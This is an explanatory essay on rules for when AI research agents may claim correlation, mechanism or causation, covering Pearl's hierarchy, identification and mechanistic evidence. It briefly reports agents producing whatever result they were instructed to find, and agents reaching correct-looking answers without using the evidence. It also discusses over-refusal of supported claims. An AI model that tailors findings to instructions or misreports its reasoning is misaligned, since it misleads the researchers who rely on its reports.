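# Teaching AI research agents when evidence supports a claim of correlation, mechanism or causation

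## Correlation, mechanism and causation, and what a rule for an AI researcher must say

Causal inference is the study of when evidence justifies concluding that one thing causes another. Epidemiologists, economists and statisticians have worked on it for decades, and most people know it through the slogan "correlation is not causation". The same problem now arises for *research agents*, which are AI systems that plan and carry out research steps (searching, analysing data, running experiments, writing conclusions) with little human direction. An agent given a hospital's records and a question about a drug, for example, chooses an analysis, runs it and drafts the paper. In the draft, it has to choose between "is associated with", "works by", "reduces" and "saved", which express different claims.

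Human authors often use stronger wording than their evidence supports. *Narrative License*, from the Computational Social Science Lab, found causal wording in the titles or abstracts of 46% of cross-sectional social-science papers, whose data come from a single point in time. Agents have the same weakness. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal thinking in games, found no reliable agent.

### The terms

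Two things are *associated*, or *correlated* in the broad sense, when they vary together in the data. For instance, people who carry a lighter get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes lung cancer. Smoking is a *confounder* here, which means a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A confounder can make the two vary together without either affecting the other. The example is from NIHR Evidence's *Glossary*, a guide to research terms from Britain's public funder of health research.

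An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Setting X to the value x is written do(X = x). Giving out lighters by lottery would be an intervention on lighter-carrying, and no one would expect it to give the winners more cancer. X *causes* Y if changing X from outside would change Y. For example, smoking causes lung cancer because getting smokers to quit lowers their rate of the disease.

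According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a change in X shows that X causes Y only if the change is "surgical", meaning that it can affect Y only through X. Giving patients a useless drug, for example, may speed their recovery through the placebo effect of taking a pill rather than through the drug itself. Critics have also objected that the account is circular, since manipulating something already means causing it to change, and that it is too human-centered, since the moon causes the tides and nobody can move the moon. Accounts built on interventions answer the second objection by leaving people out of the definition, but they remain circular. The circularity matters little for deciding what an agent may write, because the agent needs to know what a causal claim commits it to, and a definition of "cause" free of causal words would not help with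 that.

A *mechanism* is the organised set of parts and activities by which a cause produces its effect. In the greenhouse effect, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth radiates the energy back as infrared, and carbon dioxide and other gases absorb the infrared, trapping heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers proposed rival definitions for about a decade before a minimal one much like the one above gained broad acceptance.

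Evidence about causes comes from several kinds of study. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so smokers, rich people and anxious people each tend to appear in both groups in similar proportions. In an *observational study*, researchers record what happens to people who received the treatment through ordinary medical decisions or their own choice. Cochrane's *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (2024) makes roughly this distinction. Cochrane is an organisation that publishes *systematic reviews*, in which reviewers use a thorough, stated method to find as much of the research on a question as possible and then synthesise it.

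Experts who read the same studies can reach different verdicts, and *kappa* measures how far they agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a case in which two obstetricians each sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17 of them, or 85%. But one obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on about 52% (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa divides the obstetricians' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

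### Four sentences about one supplement

In an invented observational study of 10,000 people, 5,000 take a supplement and 5,000 do not. Heart attacks occur in 140 of the takers (2.8%) and 260 of the non-takers (5.2%). The *risk ratio* is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, here 2.8 / 5.2, or about 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference in risk.

The usual wording for reporting that number can wrongly imply causation. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) gives the standard method for reading a ratio below 1, which is to subtract it from 1 and report that the intervention decreases the risk by that percentage, here 46%. The method is written mainly with randomised trials in mind, where "decreases" is fair. An agent that applies it to the supplement study will calculate the percentage correctly, but the word "decreases"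 will claim that the supplement caused the difference in risk.

Here are four things the agent might write:

- Takers have fewer heart attacks than non-takers.
- The supplement protects the heart by lowering inflammation.
- Giving people the supplement would prevent heart attacks.
- The supplement saved this person.

The study establishes that takers had fewer heart attacks among these 10,000 people, because this only requires counting. With A = 1 for a taker and Y = 1 for a heart attack, the proportions are $\Pr[Y=1 \mid A=1] = 0.028$ and $\Pr[Y=1 \mid A=0] = 0.052$.

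Measuring an association is not always this simple, because most datasets leave the analyst to choose whom to include and what to adjust for. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One was to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, the other to show no correlation, and both had to use defensible methods. Each agent reported the result it was told to find. The first reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. The two estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting, because the first agent's estimate is −0.0045 per nmol/L, which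 lies inside the second agent's interval. The write-ups do conflict, since a reader can easily take "no evidence of an association" for evidence that there is none.

To write that giving people the supplement would prevent heart attacks is to compare two situations that nobody has observed: all 10,000 people taking it, and all 10,000 going without. Hernán and Robins, in *Causal Inference* (2024), write $Y^{a=1}$ for the outcome a person would have if treated and $Y^{a=0}$ for the outcome the same person would have if untreated. The treatment has an average causal effect in a population when

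$$\Pr[Y^{a=1}=1] \neq \Pr[Y^{a=0}=1].$$

The study instead compares one part of the population with another. Scientifically Sound's *‘Association’ vs ‘causation’* (2022) distinguishes association from causation in the same way. If takers and non-takers were alike in whatever else affects heart attacks, the two comparisons would give the same answer, but the four counts don't show whether they are alike. The claim also doesn't specify the dose, the duration or what aspirin is being compared with. Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone specifies the two courses of action under comparison.

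The sentence about inflammation also claims a mechanism. If the supplement actually prevents heart attacks by thinning the blood, the agent would be right to recommend it but wrong about why it works. The supplement might also prevent some heart attacks by lowering inflammation but cause just as many by raising blood pressure. The mechanism would then be real, but taking the supplement would not reduce heart attacks overall. Nobody in the invented study measured inflammation, so an agent that writes this sentence got the mechanism from somewhere else, most likely from papers it has read.

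The claim "the supplement saved this person" is about one taker who had no heart attack. It is true only if that same person would have had one without the supplement ($Y^{a=1}=0$ and $Y^{a=0}=1$). Nobody can observe both outcomes. Hernán and Robins give an example in which they stipulate both outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die if all 20 received a heart transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six of them and save six others, and nobody could identify those six from real data. In the supplement study, 4,740 of the 5,000 non-takers had no heart attack, so the absence of one in a taker is weak evidence that the supplement saved them.

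### A rule for what an agent may assert

A *behavioral specification* is a written rule for what an agent should do in given circumstances, precise enough that someone can check whether the agent complied. For causal claims, it is a function S(q, E) that takes a question q and a body of evidence E and returns the assertions the agent may make. If q is "do takers have fewer heart attacks?" and E is the supplement study, the agent may answer yes and give the two percentages. If q is "should a health service hand out the supplement?" and E is the same, the agent may give the percentages again, along with a statement that they do not establish the effect of handing it out.

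Developers already write instructions of this kind. The system prompt (the standing instructions) of *CauProphet* (2026), an agent for scientific discovery, includes instructions to distinguish correlation from intervention and to "Keep observed facts distinct from causal hypotheses". Under the same prompt, central claims that X affects Y "need a structural argument". These instructions are sensible but hard to check on their own, because two people reading the same output could disagree over whether it contains a structural argument. Kappa would measure how far they agree.

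A rule against causal language without a randomised trial would be easy to check, but it would lead to *over-refusal*, where an agent declines to endorse a claim that the evidence supports. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports that some scholars favour roughly this rule. For many questions, though, a trial is infeasible or unethical. No one has assigned people at random to decades of smoking, so an agent under this rule could not write that smoking causes lung cancer. Fa and Culjak want something nearly as strict for agents in the empirical sciences, whose outputs they would treat as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. That is a reasonable default for an agent's own new analysis of a dataset, but it is not enough for an agent that also reads and reports other people's work.

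The choice of words may matter less to readers than to the people who write such rules. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University on news coverage of a poll about Tylenol and autism. The researchers gave people three versions of the claim, saying that Tylenol use "causes" autism, that it "increases risk" or that there is "a mere link". They expected agreement to fall as the wording grew stronger, but it was about the same for all three, except that participants with a college degree were less likely to accept "causes". An agent could therefore follow a rule about verbs and still leave many readers with the belief the rule was meant to prevent. Stating plainly how the study was done seems to help. In the Computational Social Science Lab's experiments, readers were less inclined to take a finding as causal when the abstract clearly labelled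 the design. A specification should probably require that label alongside the permitted verb.

### Being right and being entitled

Suppose that next year a large trial finds that the supplement does prevent heart attacks. The agent that wrote "giving people the supplement would prevent heart attacks" from the observational study was right, but it was not entitled to the claim, because the four counts would have been the same if takers simply had healthier hearts to begin with. An agent can also be entitled to a false claim, if it reports the result of a careful trial that was misleading by chance. *Overclaiming* therefore means asserting more than the evidence at hand supports, whether or not the assertion is true.

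An agent that gets the right answer without using the evidence will also skip the evidence when doing so leads to a wrong answer, and a score for correct answers cannot distinguish it from an agent that uses the evidence. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked a coding agent to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in simulated detector data. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 3 of 8 with two others, the agent reached a result that looked right through incorrect reasoning that failed when conditions changed. Those are small numbers from a single task, but the gap between getting the right answer and using the evidence can be wide elsewhere. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% once an answer had to depend on the data supplied.

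An agent that answers from memory is still drawing on evidence, because it has read the literature, so a specification has to state what goes into E. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) addresses the case where an agent helps to work out a causal graph from data. It says the agent may summarise papers and suggest assumptions, but its suggestions are not themselves evidence, which has to come from observed data, explicit assumptions, formal procedures and the decisions of users or experts. On that view, the agent with the supplement study may bring in inflammation if it openly calls the idea an assumption or cites the papers behind it, and does not present it as a finding from the 10,000 people.

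The hard part is still to decide the content of S, which must state which evidence permits which assertion. Three well-known scientific schemes are relevant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions into those about association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a given case had something been different). The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. GRADE is a procedure that reviewers and medical guideline writers use to rate their certainty in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Bradford Hill and the developers of GRADE wrote for people, who bring a good deal of unwritten judgement to the task. Pearl meant his hierarchy to cover machines as well, but it has no rules for what to write in answer to a causal question. The question is whether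 the three schemes can become rules for what an agent may assert.

The levels of Pearl's hierarchy do not exactly match the everyday progression from correlation through mechanism to causation. Of the four sentences about the supplement, three have their own level in the hierarchy. These are the sentences about the count of heart attacks, the effect of giving people the supplement, and the person it saved. The sentence about inflammation has no separate level.

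## Pearl's causal hierarchy: which questions data can answer

Pearl's causal hierarchy has three levels, also called rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl writes that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The mathematics mostly supports using this as a rule for what an agent can assert, but there are exceptions that matter in practice.

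### The three levels

| Level | Notation | A question about the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | $P(y \mid x)$ | How common are heart attacks among people who take it? |
| Intervention (doing) | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | How common would heart attacks be if everyone took it? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | This person went without it and had a heart attack. Would taking it have prevented the attack? |

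The vertical bar means "given". The symbol $y_x$ means that the outcome would be y if X were set to x. It is Pearl's notation for the potential outcomes that Hernán and Robins write as $Y^{a=1}$ and $Y^{a=0}$. The third expression puts what would have happened before the bar and what actually happened after it.

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins use a bet to distinguish them in *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks*. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails instead of heads doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, so the intervention has zero effect. But this coin landed tails, so in the counterfactual where you guessed tails, you would have won $10,000.

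Pearl defines all three levels using a single *structural causal model*. The model contains the variables researchers observe, background factors they don't observe, a probability for each combination of background factors, and one rule per observed variable that sets its value from other variables and the background. Running the rules over the whole population and counting the results gives the probabilities for association. An intervention on X replaces the rule that sets X with a fixed value, and the rules are run again with the others unchanged. A counterfactual about a person requires working out which background factors fit what happened to them, then keeping those factors fixed, changing X and rerunning the rules.

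*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug that looks very different at different levels of the hierarchy. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. On the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure.

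- Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not.
- If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive. If they gave it to no one, 40% would.
- Of the patients who went without it and died, about 2% would have survived on it.

The doctors were choosing their patients well and the drug looks good in the records, but giving it to everyone would be disastrous. Anyone with the full model can calculate all of this, but researchers almost never have it. They have data that some unknown model produced.

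### One table, two effects

Suppose the invented supplement study also recorded exercise. Half of the 10,000 people exercise, and 80% of them take the supplement, compared with 20% of those who don't exercise. The risk of a heart attack is 2% for people who exercise and 6% for people who don't, whether or not they take the supplement.

| Group | People | Heart attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, supplement | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |
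| Exercise, no supplement | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| No exercise, supplement | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| No exercise, no supplement | 4,000 | 240 | 6% |

Takers have 80 + 60 = 140 heart attacks among 5,000 people, or 2.8%. Non-takers have 20 + 240 = 260, or 5.2%. These are the percentages the agent started with.

One model behind the table is that exercise is a confounder: people who exercise are keener on supplements, exercise protects the heart, and the supplement does nothing. To find the risk if everyone took it, use the *adjustment formula*, where z stands for a person's exercise habit:

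$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 4% whether everyone takes the supplement or no one does. The observed risk among takers is lower, 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 2.8%, because 80% of them exercise. The formula replaces the takers' mix of exercisers and non-exercisers with the mix in the whole population.

In a second model, people decide whether to take the supplement as if by coin toss. The supplement gives them energy, so 80% of takers exercise, compared with 20% of non-takers. Exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack from 6% to 2%, as before. This model produces exactly the same table. But if everyone took the supplement, 80% of the population would exercise and the risk would be 2.8%. If no one took it, the risk would be 5.2%. Among 10,000 people, the supplement would prevent 240 heart attacks.

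In the second model, the supplement works entirely through exercise, so an agent that adjusts for exercise removes the supplement's whole effect and gets the wrong answer. Studying a million people would not help, since both models predict the same proportions at any sample size. Dates would help, because the second model is wrong if people's exercise habits came before the supplement. Even then, some unrecorded difference between takers and non-takers, such as diet, could hide a real benefit or harm.

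The four counts the agent started with do put some limits on the effect. Of the 5,000 takers, 140 had heart attacks. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,000 people would have had one on the supplement, so the total with everyone taking it lies between 140 and 5,140. With no one taking it, the total lies between 260 and 5,260. The supplement might therefore prevent as many as 5,120 heart attacks or cause as many as 4,880. When the treatment and the outcome are both yes-or-no, a range calculated this way always includes zero, so the counts alone never establish even the direction of an effect. Statisticians call this method *partial identification*. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes how the range shrinks as the analyst adds assumptions, sometimes to a single number.

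### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that the supplement's two models are typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers structural causal models with a finite set of observed variables and no causal loops. A lower level *settles* a higher one for a given model if every model that has the same probabilities at the lower level also has them at the higher one. According to the theorem, the models for which any lower level settles a higher one form a set of measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them.

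Observational data alone never determine all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects. But experimental data can sometimes answer every counterfactual question. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y copies X, experiments show that Y always takes the same value as X, so they also show what would have happened in every case.

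A trial of the supplement would normally leave much more open. An enormous, flawless trial might find a 4% risk of heart attack in both arms. Each person belongs to one of four groups: those who would have a heart attack either way, those whom the supplement saves, those whom it harms, and those who would be fine either way. The risk without the supplement is the share who have a heart attack either way plus the share saved. The risk with it is the share who have one either way plus the share harmed. Both sums are 4%, so the share saved must equal the share harmed. The trial fits equally well with any value for that share from zero, where the supplement changes nobody's outcome, to 4%, where it saves 400 people in 10,000 and gives heart attacks to 400 others. Splitting the results by exercise does not narrow this range, because the share saved could still be as high as 2% of exercisers and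 6% of the rest, which averages to 4%.

The same arithmetic limits what an agent can write about one participant. If a man took the supplement in the trial and had no heart attack, the probability that it saved him is at most 4 in 96, or about 4%. If he did have a heart attack, the probability that the supplement caused it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Bareinboim and colleagues build a similar pair of models, with identical trial results, for a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, he would still have died in one model and would certainly have lived in the other.

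The theorem is weaker than Pearl's rule in one respect, because it implies only that *some* questions at the higher level stay open. An agent may still be able to answer the one it cares about. If the trial had found a risk of 1% with the supplement and 5% without, the supplement would have to save at least 4% of people, since the two risks could not otherwise differ by that much. "The supplement saves some people" is a counterfactual claim, but here it would follow from the trial alone. An agent that refused to make it because trials belong to the level of intervention would be over-refusing.

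### Two ways to earn a claim about intervention

The direct way to estimate the effect of an intervention is to run an experiment. Assigning the supplement at random breaks any link between exercise and who gets it, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the supplement's effect. An agent that controls a laboratory or a piece of software can sometimes run the experiment itself. Trials also rest on assumptions, and Wang and colleagues list two that are easy to overlook: that the treatment comes in a single version, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines can violate the second, because an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours.

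Experiments can also answer some counterfactual questions. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim discuss how people who would naturally choose one diet would have fared on another. Researchers can find out by recording what each person was about to choose and then assigning diets at random. But no experiment can measure the share of people who would do well on the treatment and badly without it, because this requires observing both outcomes for the same person.

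The other way is *identification*, which means showing that stated assumptions and available data fix a single answer. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) call a quantity identifiable if all the models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the available data also agree on that quantity. Finding two such models that disagree on it is enough to show that it is not identifiable. The two supplement models disagree in this way when the table is the only evidence.

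Researchers usually write the assumptions as a *causal diagram*, with an arrow from each variable to those whose rules use it. The arrows that are missing carry most of the information, because leaving one out asserts that there is no direct effect. For the adjustment formula, it is enough that the variables z satisfy the *back-door criterion*, which has two parts:

- Nothing in z is an effect of the treatment.
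- z blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

Exercise passes both tests in the first supplement model, where the only such path runs from the supplement back to exercise and then to heart attacks. In the second model, exercise fails the first test.

Adjustment is impossible when nobody has measured the confounder, but the *front-door formula* can sometimes still give the effect. Suppose an unrecorded trait affects both supplement-taking and heart attacks, the supplement affects heart attacks only through exercise, and the trait does not affect exercise directly. The formula then combines the supplement's effect on exercise with exercise's effect on heart attacks. Applied to the supplement table, it gives 2.8% and 5.2%, while adjustment gives 4% and 4%, and each result is correct under the causal diagram its method assumes.

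Other diagrams leave the effect undetermined, such as one in which the treatment affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both, and the data cover only the treatment and outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this diagram and identical observational data, in which the probability of the outcome under treatment is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Pearl's *do-calculus* has three rules for turning expressions that contain do() into expressions without it. Researchers have proved it complete, meaning that some sequence of the rules will derive any effect that is identifiable from the diagram and the data.

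Observational data can therefore imply an exact causal effect when combined with the right assumptions, so the rule "observational data never show causation" is false for agents unless it adds "by themselves". Statistical inference relies on assumptions too. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) points out that the main approaches to both statistical and causal inference try to turn an inductive problem into a deductive one by adding assumptions from which the conclusion follows. With the supplement table, an agent is entitled to write, "If exercise habits came first, and nothing else affects both supplement use and heart attacks, the supplement makes no difference to the risk." It needs evidence for both conditions before it can drop the "if".

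### Whether causal questions need their own notation

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that the do() symbol is unnecessary and ordinary probability is enough, provided the analyst writes down a joint distribution over every situation of interest. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so the data can show longer headaches among people who take more, even though aspirin shortens headaches. The analyst adds a second set of variables for a world in which someone else sets the dose, and states what the two worlds have in common: headaches are equally severe in both, and a given dose has the same effect on a headache of given severity. Standard probability then gives the right answer. Ferreira (2019), in *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics*, had already argued that conventional probability can handle causal problems, and derived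 the first two rules of the do-calculus from it.

This is a good argument about notation, but the theorem still applies. The claim that a dose works the same way in both worlds is a causal assumption, and nobody can infer it from the observed data. For the supplement, an analyst who assumes that the share of people who exercise would stay at 50% if everyone took it gets 4%, while one who assumes that the share would rise to 80% gets 2.8%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that causal questions need substantial assumptions, and they seem to be right that their disagreement with Pearl is mostly about what the word "statistical" covers.

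Their more practical complaint about counterfactuals is also that a standard structural causal model holds every background factor fixed when one imagines a different action. If your friend had taken a larger dose of aspirin, her age and weight would have been the same, but there is little reason to hold the tablet's random manufacturing error fixed, since it would have been a different tablet. Writing out the joint distribution lets the analyst choose which factors to hold fixed.

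Many statisticians and epidemiologists work with potential outcomes instead of structural models. They usually make two assumptions. *Consistency* means that a person who takes the treatment has the outcome $Y^{a=1}$. *Ignorability* means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated is unrelated to how they would fare with or without treatment. If each of these groups includes both treated and untreated people, the two assumptions justify the adjustment formula. Wang and colleagues show that structural models and diagrams contain close counterparts of both. The potential outcomes approach requires fewer assumptions, because ignorability concerns a single effect, while a structural model with independent background factors makes assumptions about the whole system. But diagrams make ignorability easier to judge, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. A cardiologist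 can say whether anything affects both exercise and supplement use, while few people have intuitions about the independence of potential outcomes.

An agent's specification should require the agent to state the assumptions that connect the data to the intervention, whichever of these languages it uses. Requiring do() would exclude sound work written in another notation without ruling out unsound work that uses the symbol.

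### Whether to climb to the counterfactual level

Some statisticians strongly disagree with the idea, suggested by the image of a ladder, that higher is better. Pearl and collaborators propose that doctors choose treatments partly by estimating who would be saved and who would be harmed. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and prefer traditional decision theory, which compares the outcomes expected under each treatment. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects that when the outcome is death, choosing treatments by counterfactuals will in general lead to more deaths.

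Suppose 4% of patients die without a drug and 3% die with it. The drug may save 4% of patients and kill a different 3%, or it may save 1% and kill no one. In the first case, a policymaker who gives a death caused by treatment twice the weight of a death prevented would score the drug at 4 − 6 = −2 and withhold it, and 100 more people in every 10,000 would die. Some people would accept those extra deaths because they think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. That is a moral judgement, but they can't learn from any trial whether the drug kills 3% of patients or none.

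Mueller and Pearl replied that only a counterfactual analysis would detect the harm in one of their examples. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers that they used observational data in their own analysis but not in the other side's. It argues that the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if both use the same data and Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions. An agent advising a health service can usually avoid this dispute, because the service needs to know what will happen if it hands out the supplement. But courts and patients do ask counterfactual questions about who is to blame or what might have been. To answer those, the agent has to give a range or add assumptions that are hard to test.

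### The hierarchy as a rule for agents

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) applies the hierarchy to agents by proposing a standard record for their claims, in which each causal claim is listed with its level, evidence and causal assumptions. If the evidence does not identify the answer, the agent reports the range of answers the evidence supports, if there is one, and names the missing evidence. Given only the supplement study's four counts, such an agent would report a range from 5,120 heart attacks prevented to 4,880 caused, and ask for a trial or for data on confounders. Such a report is much more useful than a warning that correlation is not causation. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether their design improves agents' conclusions.

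They also argue that agents cannot move up the ladder by debating. If all the evidence is observational, no amount of debate justifies a narrower range than the data and the agreed assumptions allow. Debate can help by bringing out a new assumption or new evidence, but agreement among the agents adds nothing on its own.

The TRACE design includes a simple test for *rung collapse*, the mistake of answering a question about intervention or counterfactuals with evidence of association only. Software flags passages that move from "is associated with" to "therefore we should administer". This would catch the crudest overclaims, but it would also flag a careful paper that used a defensible adjustment to get from an association to a recommendation. A flag should therefore lead to a check of the assumptions, not an automatic refusal.

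The hierarchy sorts questions well, and benchmark designers have used its levels to organise tests of causal reasoning. It helps much less with deciding how confident an agent should be. The theorem treats the probabilities at each level as known exactly, while real studies only estimate them. A trial with 20 people in each arm and a trial with 20,000 both address the question of intervention, but at a risk of 4% the small one would most likely have zero or one heart attack in each arm. A trial can also lose half its participants. A large observational study with well-measured confounders might then be a better guide to the supplement's effect, even though its data come from a lower level.

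Knowing the level of a claim also does not reveal whether its assumptions are true. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that no amount of experimental data can verify an assumption strong enough to license counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general, even when the time order of the variables is known. Data can still refute some assumptions. Both supplement models imply that, among people with the same exercise habits, takers and non-takers have the same risk, so a table showing different risks would have ruled out both models. Yang and Bareinboim show that such tests become harder as the assumptions move up the hierarchy, which is a reason for an agent to answer at the lowest level that meets the user's need.

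The assumptions must therefore come from somewhere other than the data under analysis, and a specification has to state where. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* argues that agents should not supply the arrows of a causal diagram or even their directions. An agent working without an expert would then reach mostly conditional conclusions, such as that the supplement has no effect if exercise came first but a large effect if the supplement came first. This rule seems too strict where the literature already settles the question. For example, an agent should be able to cite the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and draw the arrow.

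Mechanism underlies all three levels of the hierarchy. In a structural causal model, the rules that set each variable represent the mechanisms, and the three levels follow from these rules. This is why the sentence about inflammation has no level of its own. A claim about mechanism can involve more than one level. The claim that the supplement works by getting people to exercise is partly about interventions, since it implies that handing out the supplement would increase exercise and that more exercise would reduce heart attacks. But to calculate how much of the benefit comes through exercise, an analyst has to ask what a person's risk would be if they took the supplement while exercising only as much as they would have without it. This is a counterfactual that combines two incompatible situations in one person.

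## Mechanism: what it adds to a causal claim and when it misleads

The claim that the supplement prevents heart attacks by lowering inflammation, like the earlier one about exercise, contains two causal claims: that the supplement lowers inflammation, and that lowering inflammation prevents heart attacks. Establishing both usually takes more causal evidence than running one trial and counting heart attacks. People mistake mechanism for a stage between correlation and causation because they also use the word for a plausible guess, which takes hardly any evidence.

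### Stories, measurements and interventions

The weakest kind of mechanistic evidence is a plausible story. For example, an agent finds that people who take a supplement have fewer heart attacks. It has read that the supplement contains an anti-inflammatory compound and that inflammation contributes to heart disease, so it explains the result by saying that the supplement reduces inflammation. If these people had suffered more heart attacks, the agent could have found a paper linking the supplement to high blood pressure and used that as the explanation instead. When an agent could have explained either result this easily, its explanation adds little support to the one it found.

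Researchers can also measure the intermediate steps. Suppose they test the blood of all 10,000 people in the supplement study and find high inflammation in 28% of takers and 52% of non-takers. Heart attacks occur in 5% of people with high inflammation and 3.3% of everyone else. The data now seem to show every step from taking the supplement to having fewer heart attacks.

Yet the same figures would appear if neither the supplement nor inflammation had any effect and exercise explained both associations. Each measured step is itself an association and can have its own confounders. In the earlier model where exercise is a confounder, suppose 20% of people who exercise have high inflammation, compared with 60% of those who don't. Of the takers, 80% exercise, so 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% of them have high inflammation. The people with high inflammation are 1,000 exercisers with a 2% risk of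 a heart attack and 3,000 non-exercisers with a 6% risk, so their average risk is 5%.

Intervening on the steps is much more informative. Researchers could assign the supplement at random and measure inflammation, and in a separate trial lower inflammation by some other means and count heart attacks. Ridker and colleagues ran a trial of the second kind, CANTOS (2017), in 10,061 people who had already had a heart attack. They injected an antibody that blocks an inflammatory signal without affecting cholesterol. On the middle dose, the yearly rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 3.86 per 100 people, against 4.50 on placebo. An agent could cite this as good evidence that inflammation contributes to heart disease.

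If a trial showed that the supplement lowered inflammation, that result and CANTOS together would still not establish that the supplement prevents heart attacks. The supplement might lower inflammation too little, or only in people who were unlikely to have a heart attack anyway, or it might do separate harm. In CANTOS, the antibody led to more fatal infections than placebo, and total deaths did not clearly fall. Intervening on every step provides something close to evidence for the overall effect, but it misses effects through any route that nobody thought to test.

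### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in medicine normally needs two things: evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Their case, together with later work by Williamson and others, runs roughly like this:

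1. Two things can be associated without one causing the other, because of confounding, bias or chance.
2. Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out these explanations. If nothing could carry an influence from the supplement to the heart, the association must have another source.
3. Evidence of a mechanism can mislead too, because most treatments act through several mechanisms, and some may cancel others out.
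4. Evidence of a difference in outcomes covers the net result of all the mechanisms, including unknown ones.
5. So each kind of evidence makes up for the weakness of the other, and a causal claim normally needs both.

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, which ranks evidence about treatments largely by study design and puts randomised trials near the top, accept most of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that two kinds of evidence can help each other without both being necessary. *Exposing the Vanities* (2011), by the philosopher Jeremy Howick, makes this case and defends mechanistic reasoning only in a qualified form. A large, well-run trial deals with confounding through its design, so doctors can learn that a drug works without knowing how. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for pain during the roughly seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 that it blocks the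 production of prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation.

*Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2014), by Clarke, Russo, Williamson and colleagues, replies that a causal claim needs evidence that some mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details. A good trial provides some of that evidence, because once researchers have ruled out chance and bias, something must connect the aspirin to the relief.

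This reply deals with the aspirin case, but it makes the thesis much weaker. If one trial can supply both kinds of evidence, the thesis will rarely rule out a claim that evidence-based medicine allows. The thesis matters most when a trial's result conflicts with what people already know. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections years earlier, divided them at random and had someone pray for one group. Patients in that group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost nobody concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because chance was a far better explanation given what physics and medicine imply about mechanisms.

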